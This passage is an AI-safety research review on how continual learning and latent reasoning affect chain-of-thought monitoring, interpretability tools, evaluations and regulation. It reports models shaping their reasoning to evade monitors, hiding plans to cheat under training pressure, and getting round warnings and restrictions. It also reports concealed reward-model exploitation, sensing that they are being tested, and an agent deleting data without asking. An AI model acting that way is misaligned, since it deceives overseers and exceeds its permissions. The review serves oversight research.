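Researchers treat a model's ability to control its chain of thought as an early warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning text might be able to mislead a monitor. They measure this ability by giving the model instructions about its reasoning text, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question.

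In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and colleagues concluded that models' ability to control their chains of thought was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions to control its reasoning in only 0.3 per cent of 10,000-character chains of thought. The study also found that reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold.

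About six months later, results for Astra reversed both findings. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control also increased during reinforcement learning. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.3 per cent, because shorter text is easier to control, but the three models differ widely at the same length.

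A fall in monitorability can also distort other safety results. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor judge misbehaviour from the chain of thought. It flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of it the monitor catches:

flags = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share detected

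The flags alone can't show how much Astra's behaviour improved, because the two models could have misbehaved equally often if the monitor had detected less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. Lower detection probably isn't the whole explanation, since Astra also did better in tests that don't depend on reading its reasoning. When the models met a warning or restriction during a task, for example, Astra tried to get round it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol.

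### Is architecture to blame?

After press reports that Astra uses a looped design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended the company's record on monitoring. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, quotes him as expecting monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture. His essay a few days later, *An Alien Mind* (2026), gives none, but it does explain why OpenAI can rely less and less on the chain of thought:

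- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

All three could happen in an ordinary transformer with fixed weights. If Pachocki is right, findings about the chain of thought will become outdated even if developers never adopt latent reasoning.

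Mowshowitz agrees that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains everything, because the fall was larger than earlier trends suggested and the effect of reinforcement learning on control had reversed. He suspects that the looped design contributed, and mentions that newer pre-training data may contain many examples of companies monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating the cause. A specific cause, such as the training data, would be better news, because developers might be able to remove it.

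The decline has continued in at least some respects. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### Findings that depend on text

Measured rates, such as how often a model mentions a hint or how many of its phrases a reader can't understand, are the results least likely to carry over to latent reasoning, because they are measurements of text. A COCONUT-style model that replaces all its written steps with vectors has no written reasoning to measure. Researchers would have to measure the rates again for a looped transformer, because its text may cover less of the reasoning.

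Latent reasoning also weakens METR's defence of unfaithful reasoning, which is that an unmentioned hint matters little if a model has to write out any complicated plan. A model that can reason latently may not have to write such plans out. Astra gives some idea of what to expect, because its monitorability fell most in the cases where it wrote the least text.

The warning from the hint studies still applies. A plausible explanation may not describe what produced the answer, and that is equally true of an English translation of a model's activations. If a program translated the activations into three signs of allergy, a doctor would have no more reason to believe the translation than the original chain of thought.

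### Tests that could work on another readout

The test designs are more likely to carry over, because most of them need only some record of the reasoning and a way to change it. The table shows how researchers could adapt them.

| Test | With written reasoning | With latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Look for the hint in the text | Look for the hint in a translation of the vectors |
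| Truncation | Cut the text short and ask for an answer | Allow fewer loops or latent steps |
| Editing | Change a sentence | Replace a vector with one from another problem |
| Prediction | Give a monitor the text | Give a monitor the vectors or their translation |

Truncation is the easiest to adapt. Geiping and colleagues effectively truncated Huginn's reasoning by running it with a single loop, and it solved none of the mathematics problems that it could solve with 32 loops. The result shows that the model needed the extra computation, but not what that computation was. Editing is harder to adapt, because a replaced vector may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. A changed answer might then show only that the edit had disrupted the model.

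Hint tests give ambiguous results when they rely on a translator. If a translation doesn't mention the hint, either the vectors didn't contain it or the translator missed it. Researchers could check the translator on cases where they know what the vectors contain, but it might still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Prediction tests avoid much of this difficulty because they score the monitor's judgement rather than the accuracy of the translation. Suppose a monitor scores 0.50 when it sees only a model's actions and 0.65 when it also sees translated vectors. The translation has added 0.15, even if it leaves out some of the reasoning. If written reasoning raises the score to 0.80 for a similar model, a developer can see how much monitorability it would lose by switching to latent reasoning.

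A readout with a good average score could still have important gaps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend stress tests that search for questions it can't answer. They also note that latent steps might not be completely opaque, because researchers can sometimes convert a model's internal vectors into the tokens they most resemble. The prediction tests could show whether these conversions are useful.

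### Training pressure on whatever an overseer watches

Developers could try to stop a model from cheating by penalising it whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals And Then Lie About It* reports that when Baker and colleagues tried this, the models learned to hide their intention to cheat. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

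OpenAI therefore has a rule against supervising the reasoning directly. Pachocki writes that the company hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users partly to protect it from such pressure in the long term. Following the rule doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays monitorable, since Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

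This lesson should carry over to latent reasoning, because the incentive is the same whether the reasoning is in text or vectors. If a developer penalises a model whenever a translator finds deception in its vectors, the model could learn to represent deception in a way that the translator misses. The developer could reduce this risk by using the translator only for testing, not for training.

But leaving the reasoning alone achieves less when it is latent. A written chain of thought starts out readable because pre-training taught the model to imitate human text, so a developer who avoids putting pressure on it helps preserve that readability. Latent vectors don't start out readable, and they may never become so even if nobody penalises them.

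Continual learning makes the rule harder to follow. Suppose an assistant shows users its reasoning and updates its weights from their ratings. A user who dislikes a frank remark in the reasoning may give a low rating, and the assistant may learn to leave such remarks out. The developer could hide the reasoning from users, as OpenAI did, or exclude the reasoning tokens from the update. Neither would fully solve the problem, because the ratings would still change the weights that produce both the answers and the reasoning.

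The boundary is even less clear for agents with persistent memory, because their notes are partly reasoning and partly work that the developer wants to improve. Rewarding an agent for notes that its overseers approve of may make the notes less honest, while rewarding it only for success in later sessions may make them compressed and harder to read. A developer who trains the notes but leaves the chain of thought alone could therefore still be training the agent to hide what it is doing.

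## Whether interpretability tools survive these changes

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's written reasoning or its notes can still examine its activations. But researchers have fitted most interpretability tools to one set of weights, usually those of a model that does its long reasoning in text. The tools might not work after the weights change, or on reasoning that never becomes text.

### What each tool is fitted to

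Let h be a model's activation vector for one token at one layer. A simple probe for false statements is a vector w whose dot product w·h is high when the model reads a false statement and low when it reads a true one. A steering vector, such as the Assistant Axis, is the model's average activation on one set of prompts minus its average on a contrasting set. If the first set contains honest answers and the second dishonest ones, adding the vector to h pushes the model towards honesty.

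A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks h into parts:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Training finds a large dictionary of directions dᵢ such that only a few of the aᵢ are nonzero for any one token. A person or another model then labels each direction, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable. Circuit analysis depends most directly on the weights, because a circuit is a structure in them.

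Probes, steering vectors and SAEs rely on a direction keeping its meaning. If an update rotates the direction for falsehood by an angle φ, the old probe's signal is multiplied by cos φ, so a 60-degree rotation would halve it. The probe would still produce scores, with no sign that anything was wrong. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that fine-tuning does rotate one such direction, the one for refusal.

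### Old readers on new weights

Some of the clearest measurements of this loss concern a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a short English description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

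FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs made for four open models, unchanged, to 20 fine-tuned copies of each model. Other researchers had trained the copies with light adapters to conceal a secret word. The table shows how the average score changed on prompts about the secret word and on neutral prompts, and how far the fine-tuning had moved the activations. A movement of 1 is about the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

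| Model | Shift in activations, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Three of the four NLAs carried over with little or no loss. Llama's NLA lost much more, but its original score was so high that it still did about as well as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen. Most of Llama's loss was on prompts about what the copies had learned, which is what an auditor would most want to read. A developer who tested the NLA only on neutral prompts would have seen about a quarter of the loss.

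The original NLA was unusable on a more heavily trained model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. Months of learning in deployment would probably change a model more than a light adapter does and less than 5.5 trillion tokens of training would, and the experiment included no cases in between.

Refitting a tool to the new weights doesn't guarantee that it will find what the model has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about a study of biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training had taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The SAE they trained for this model on generic text had directions for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes,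 but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditing agents had succeeded when their SAE was trained on the same data as the model. For an assistant that learns from its users, that data would include their private conversations.

### Studying the change itself

Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find out what training has changed. The simplest method runs both versions on the same input x and subtracts their activations:

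Δ(x) = h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₀)

Comparing two versions of a model suits continual learning, because the developer has a tested version, θ₀, to compare the updated one with. The comparison also filters out much of what the two versions share, so an auditor has less to search through.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave these differences to the verbalizers and recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned copies. The prompts never mentioned or asked about the word, and the copies didn't have to write anything. The best readings often came from tokens before the user's message, such as the standard instructions. The researchers also checked how often each copy's readings contained the other copies' words. Most words appeared mainly in the readings for the right copy, but "book" appeared in the readings for every copy, so finding it was weak evidence that it was a copy's secret word.

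Broad changes in behaviour were harder to identify. The researchers also tested NLAs on three copies of Qwen that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. They compared NLAs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simple methods and needs no training. Audits based on NLAs scored 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions tended to open with comments on genre and format, which the auditing agent often mistook for the main finding.

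Each copy in these tests had learned one narrow thing. After thousands of updates, Δ would combine many changes, and the largest could hide the rest. Even these tests showed signs of this: token positions that revealed the secret word tended not to reveal that the model was concealing something. A developer could compare each version with the previous one as well as with θ₀, so that months of other changes don't hide a small one.

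### What refitting costs

The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. If the weights changed every five hours, as in Cursor's fastest schedule, the model would be updated seven more times before the NLA was ready. Training a new NLA after every nightly update would take about 210,000 processor-hours a year. If each customer had separate weights, the developer would need that many processor-hours for each customer.

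Researchers could refit simpler tools often enough to keep up with a model's updates. Fitting the Jacobian lens, described below, to every layer of another model with 27 billion weights took about three hours on at most three processors. A probe usually takes even less compute, if its labels are still valid. Labels for true and false statements don't depend on the model, but labels for when a model is deceiving might, because an updated model could deceive in new ways.

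Another option is to keep the old reader, which takes a lot of compute to train, and train a small adapter that translates the new activations into the old format. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did this between entirely different models, using an NLA made for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier that identified behavioural properties from the NLA's descriptions was 95.3 per cent accurate on Qwen and 84.9 to 94.4 per cent accurate on the others. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) took a tool that describes SAE directions and used adapters to apply it to smaller models. For one of them, this worked better than a tool trained on that model. But an adapter can only translate into what the old reader can describe, so these results don't show that it would help with something new.

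### Numbers in COCONUT's vectors

Latent reasoning may be easier to read than it looks. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied COCONUT and CODI in two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. CODI is a method similar to COCONUT that trains latent reasoning to match the same model's written reasoning. They read each latent step by using the model's output matrix to find the ten tokens that its vector most resembled.

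In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In COCONUT's vectors, "30", "40" and "70" appeared in that order, each as the top token at some step. Across the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete valid solution in 65 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they searched for five unrelated solutions of the same length, they found at least one in only 2 to 8 per cent. Both searches could also take numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the rate for valid solutions fell to between 8 and 17 per cent for three of the four models, because their vectors usually contained the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

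The researchers also looked for solutions without knowing the right one. They guessed what a step might be, changed a number in the question and checked whether the token changed to match. If the number of crosswords Carmen solved was changed to 6, for instance, "30" should become "60". For COCONUT on GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67 per cent if it had to pass all three. COCONUT on the larger Llama model did up to 49 percentage points worse.

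These models had learned to reason latently from written solutions, which may be why their vectors were so readable. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without the vectors. So the experiment shows that existing methods can read short arithmetic in models that have learned to imitate written arithmetic.

Developers might also want to keep latent steps close to language to make training more stable. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), training COCONUT and CODI becomes unstable as the number of latent steps grows, and the vectors lose their differences in meaning. SIM-CoT counters this by adding a decoder during training that ties each vector to a written step.

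### The J-space

The Jacobian lens looks for words a model is ready to say, even if it never says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer, and

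scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

ranks every token in the vocabulary. Here W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each token thus has its own direction in the activations, and the J-space is the set of activations that result from combining a few of these directions. This set accounts for only a small part of what a model represents. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

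In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and a prompt injection in search results. During safety tests, the lens readings sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick". The lens only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

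Gurnee and colleagues studied ordinary transformers, while Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens to the looped models Ouro and Huginn. They first fitted it as they would for an ordinary model, from each layer to the end of the computation. For Ouro's first three loops, it returned only punctuation. The lens had failed because its averages don't carry meaning across the boundary between loops, but an auditor could have concluded that nothing was happening in those loops.

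Fitting a separate lens to each loop made the reasoning readable. Wang and Reid asked Ouro about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the lens showed "boots" and "footwear". By the second it showed "Italy", which isn't in the question, and "Italy" remained in the later loops. In Huginn, a lens could read only about two loops back from the point it was fitted to, but a lens fitted at one loop worked almost perfectly at others. On a similar riddle, Huginn wrongly answered "the Euro", and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy in any loop.

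The researchers changed these representations and confirmed that this affected the models' behaviour. In Ouro, they had to maintain a change through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. This could weaken safety methods that steer a model, because a correction applied once might disappear one loop later.

### Descriptions in English

NLAs can express more than the lens because they produce sentences instead of ranking single tokens. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

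NLAs also detected signs in the model's activations that it suspected it was being tested, in more than 5 per cent of its responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote this suspicion down. Nobody can check such readings against the model's true beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, expecting the measured suspicion to fall. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

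Individual NLA descriptions can be wrong. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that the standard training method adds more unsupported details over time, even as the descriptions become more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. Activation oracles have a similar problem. Their scores changed by up to 10 per cent when researchers reworded a question, and the question can suggest a plausible answer.

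### Would readers make up for missing text?

The case for optimism is that these tools matter most when there is no text to read. A tool that adds little when a model writes out a clear chain of thought could be an overseer's best evidence when the reasoning is latent. Findings about the J-space also suggest that models do much of their silent reasoning with concepts they could put into words. Huginn strengthens this argument because it learned latent reasoning during pre-training, without written solutions to imitate, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe had warned that their simpler method might fail on such models.

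But Huginn is a small model that writes a token about every 16 loops and was trained with varying numbers of loops, which probably kept its intermediate states close to words. A model that took 10,000 latent steps before writing anything would be under much less pressure to keep its states close to words. Some information may also be impossible to verbalise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it. Probes and SAEs might therefore find things that an NLA would miss.

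NLAs built at release may still miss concepts that the model learns later. The NLA for the altered Haiku model did find the concept that the SAE missed, and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the study never appeared in the NLA's own training text. But the researchers had built that NLA from a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the fictional documents. An NLA built from the release weights would lack that knowledge. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did use NLAs built from the original models, but the secret words were ordinary ones like "moon" and "salt", which those models had already learned.

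A harder test would use a concept that the original model lacks. Researchers could train a model on thousands of payments until it recognised a kind of fraud that has no name, then read its activations with one NLA built from the old weights and another built from the new ones. The old NLA might describe the concept only as "irregular invoice". To measure how much this matters, the researchers could ask people to use each description to predict which payments the model would flag.

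Even a good reader would need a lot of compute to cover long latent reasoning. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing 10,000 latent steps would take five million tokens. An overseer could run probes, which need little compute, on every step and use the NLA only where a probe flagged a problem, but would then miss whatever the probes weren't trained to detect. The tools would also be harder to check. Researchers can now compare a reading with what the model wrote or with a known written solution. If a model reasons latently about a problem that nobody has solved, they would have to rely on changing the activations and observing what happens.

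## Testing a system that changes after the test

A developer who can't read an update in a model's activations can still test how the model behaves. Developers and government institutes already rely on such tests before release. But Oxford AIGI points out that if the model keeps learning, the test reports gradually come to describe a version that nobody uses any more.

### What a clean result proves

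As an illustration, suppose a company gives an assistant 3,000 independent tasks in which it could leak private data, and it never does. The true failure rate could still be above zero. But if it were 0.1 per cent, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be only

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, as long as the tasks are typical of real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that real use can change, because people adapt to a system's answers and find new uses for it.

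The result applies only to the version that took the test. Suppose the assistant then learns from its work, and the company can guarantee that no single update changes the probability of any outcome by more than 0.05 percentage points. After k updates, the failure rate in per cent satisfies

pₖ ≤ 0.1 + 0.05k

The bound is 0.6 per cent after ten updates and about 18 per cent after a year of nightly updates. These bounds are for the case where every update does as much harm as the limit allows. In practice the rate might barely change, or even fall. If nothing limits the size of an update, the 3,000 trials give no bound even after one update.

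The company couldn't get its guarantee from testing, so the limit on how much an update can raise the failure rate has to come from the way the system learns. To confirm by testing that one update had added less than 0.05 points, the company would need about 6,000 trials without a failure, twice as many as in the original evaluation. Those trials would give it a new result for the updated version, so it would no longer need the guarantee.

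### One model, one document

One of Chan's two examples of safety work that assumes a single model is the model card, a document that reports a model's test results. According to Chan, the EU's AI Act and a US government risk framework require or recommend such documents. Developers can publish a new card for each major release, but a model that changes every day has no clear releases. Oxford AIGI asks whether such a model becomes a new version after a million conversations or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary.

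Chan's other example is preference-based training, in which people or other models judge a model's answers and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more likely. The developer does this once, and every user gets the result. If each user's copy then learns different things, there is no longer one model to train. The judgements may also go out of date, because they are about an earlier version's answers.

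How serious this is depends on how many models there are and how often and how much each one changes. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that learns about its business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day, and testing each one 3,000 times would take more than 2 billion trials a day. In another scenario, half of the world's adults have an assistant that continually learns about their lives.

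### Evaluating trajectories

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update. They propose studying how the system changes as it learns.

A system's internal state, including its memories and weights, is too large to compare directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile b. The profile covers what the system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A release test measures only the first profile, b₀. The sequence of profiles that follows is the system's trajectory, and copies with different users will follow different trajectories.

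Evaluators would first build a sandbox in which many copies of the system go through long series of sessions. Some inputs would come from the evaluators and some from simulated users who react to the system's answers, and the system could choose others itself. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and run ordinary tests to measure b.

They would then train a monitor on these records to predict a deployed copy's later profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. For the agent that deleted the database, such a monitor might have warned after the second note that the agent would soon stop asking before risky deletions.

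Switching off learning also stops the system from learning from the test itself. But it doesn't solve a related problem that Oxford AIGI describes. A system might learn from ordinary use to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously in response.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that could defeat their proposal. The first is chaos, which also limits weather forecasting. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled with each session, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only ten sessions.

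The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, regions of behaviour that draw in nearby trajectories and are hard to leave. In Roth and colleagues' word game, models that cheated once almost always went on cheating. This may be an example, although the models had also learned where to find the solution. If one history in 1,000 leads to a harmful attractor, a sandbox with 100 histories has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. No number of good trajectories can rule out either obstacle, although a single trajectory can reveal one.

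The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how common these problems are. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out, starting with today's memory systems. They also want developers to prefer learning methods that are easier to forecast, such as update rules under which small differences shrink. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later essay in the sequence on continual learning, recommends work on sandboxes and monitors, but its authors are unsure whether anyone can overcome the obstacles.

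### Why months of memory are hard to imitate

A sandbox test can only show what a system learns from the experience the sandbox provides, and realistic experience is hard to simulate for agents with memory. *PersistBench* (2026) gives models constructed sets of memories and checks whether they bring up facts in the wrong setting or flatter the user. This tests how a model uses the memories it is given, but not how an agent would form them.

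*Long-Horizon Memory Benchmark* comes closer to the scale of real use. Each user's synthetic records cover 15 months across 16 applications and average 2.2 million tokens, and the user's habits and tastes change in response to life events. To show that an assistant's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent after six months, an evaluator would need about 3,000 separate six-month histories without a failure. At the benchmark's rate, those histories would total about 2.6 billion tokens. A large developer could probably afford that, so length alone may be a manageable problem.

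Mallen, of Redwood Research, argues that a developer may be able to make a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but not to reproduce the long causal chain behind the real one. Because of its first note, the database agent deleted without asking in the second session. It wrote its third note partly because the user had not objected to those deletions. An evaluator could put the third note in a synthetic memory, but only after guessing that the agent would write it.

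Real memories have also been through selection. Over thousands of sessions, an agent rewrites some notes, deletes others and keeps using the rest. A kind of note that is rare at first may become common because the agent keeps copying it. Someone who generates a whole memory at once has no reason to include that kind of note.

Simulated users can recreate some of this, but if they are slightly more patient or consistent than real people, the error may compound from session to session. A developer could instead copy the memories stored for users who consent. These would be realistic, but they would contain private information, and an older model would have written them.

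Testers may not need to recreate months of memory for every kind of agent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be enough for agents whose updates are text and sufficiently bounded. Several of the experiments on agents with memory give some reason for doubt, because a few readable notes caused large changes in behaviour.

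### What the remedies cost and miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-testing | Staff and compute for every copy that learns separately | Failures that start and do harm between tests |
| Release of tested snapshots | Users wait for improvements, and their own copies don't learn | Harm from untested versions inside the company |
| Limits on updates | The system learns less | Small changes that have large effects |
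| Monitoring in use | Continual checks, and less privacy for users | Failures unlike those the monitor was built to find |

*Periodic re-testing* keeps the uncertainty from growing indefinitely. In the illustration, running 3,000 trials without a failure after every tenth update would keep the bound from rising above 0.6 per cent. Mallen warns that re-testing needs the auditing team, which may already be working on the next model.

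*Releasing tested snapshots* restores the conditions that current evaluations need. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep their least restricted learners mostly internal and release snapshots as fast as they can test them.

However, testing many candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a company tests 20 snapshots that each have a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials, but the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the company releases whichever one passes, it can't claim the usual 95 per cent confidence.

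*Limits on updates* can restrict how long a system learns, how much it stores or how much its behaviour changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping it from accumulating experience once forecasts are no longer reliable, and Mallen suggests periodically deleting its memory. Oxford AIGI proposes separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. Chan presents a similar idea, keeping a core of values fixed while other beliefs change, as an open research question.

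*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* sketches a way to limit how far an updated model's behaviour can move from that of the original, tested model. While the updated model writes an answer, the system adds up how far its token choices diverge from the original's. If the total passes a threshold, the original model takes over. Because the comparison is always with the tested model, the bound doesn't grow with the number of updates. It is still loose for rare failures. If the original model fails 0.1 per cent of the time, even a threshold of 0.1 nats per answer (a nat is a unit of divergence) would allow a failure rate of up to about 3.7 per cent.

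*Monitoring in use* is the only one of the four that observes the system people are actually using. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that the literature repeatedly recommends watching for changes in an agent's memory and retrieved material, its tools, and its environment or workload. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that a system treats equivalent cases alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. This check still works when the laws change, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, but it would miss a system that had become equally bad in both cases.

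Developers calibrate monitors on the released model. As the system learns, those monitors may raise false alarms about things it now does well and miss new kinds of failure, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues. Some arrangements for overseeing untrusted AI systems also assume that the model stays fixed. Monitoring is more useful if an alarm can pause learning or undo recent updates, because otherwise the failure may continue after someone has noticed it.

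### Laws and company frameworks

Under *Article 43* of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* explains that changes from learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

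This exception suits a system that learns in a narrow way, such as a scanner that adjusts its sensitivity within a fixed range. It fits a language model poorly, because the provider can't list in advance everything the model might learn from its users. The provider could commit to a limit, such as a maximum failure rate on a named test, but it's unclear whether this would count as determining the changes.

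The rule also covers only high-risk systems, such as those that can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, so many general assistants would fall outside it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rule will not apply until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

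Other rules depend on how much compute was used to train a model. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) gives parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53 as examples. Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do at release, and it becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities in use. The paper also describes a case in which a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but may be least able to foresee or detect it, so it is unclear who should be liable.

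Companies' own safety frameworks also focus on assessing and reducing risks before deployment, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers say that monitoring after release is becoming more common, and that the code of practice under the AI Act requires it. They also suggest monitoring as a response to continual learning, though they think its value will depend on how developers implement the learning.

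Wilf-Townsend points out that monitoring every user's copy could intrude on privacy. Regulators might instead set rules for how developers allow their models to change. Such rules would put the duty on the companies with the most expertise, but would be hard to enforce if people ran and trained their copies on their own computers.

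## Arguments that results from static models will carry over

Research on static models produces several kinds of thing that could carry over to systems that learn:

- *Findings* are claims about how models behave or work, such as a flattery rate of 3 per cent.
- *Methods* are ways of producing findings, such as asking a model the same probe questions before and after an update.
- *Working habits and institutions* are the arrangements under which people use the methods, such as testing before release or keeping a model's reasoning out of its training.

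An argument that methods will carry over may give little reason to think that findings will. For example, an auditor's scenarios could remain useful for years after the scores from their first use no longer apply to any system.

### The starting point

A learning agent has to start from something, and developers will probably start from a static model. This gives the first argument for carry-over:

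1. A learning agent begins with the character that its developer trained into a static model.
2. An agent's character affects what it learns from its experience.
3. So findings about the static model remain informative about the agent later on.

To see how the second premise might work, suppose an agent's cost estimate is far too high, but the client misreads it and praises it. An honest agent writes a note to correct the figure, while a less honest one writes that clients like high estimates. The same event makes the first agent more careful and the second more willing to mislead. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make a model's trained character hard to override, even with a lot of fine-tuning.

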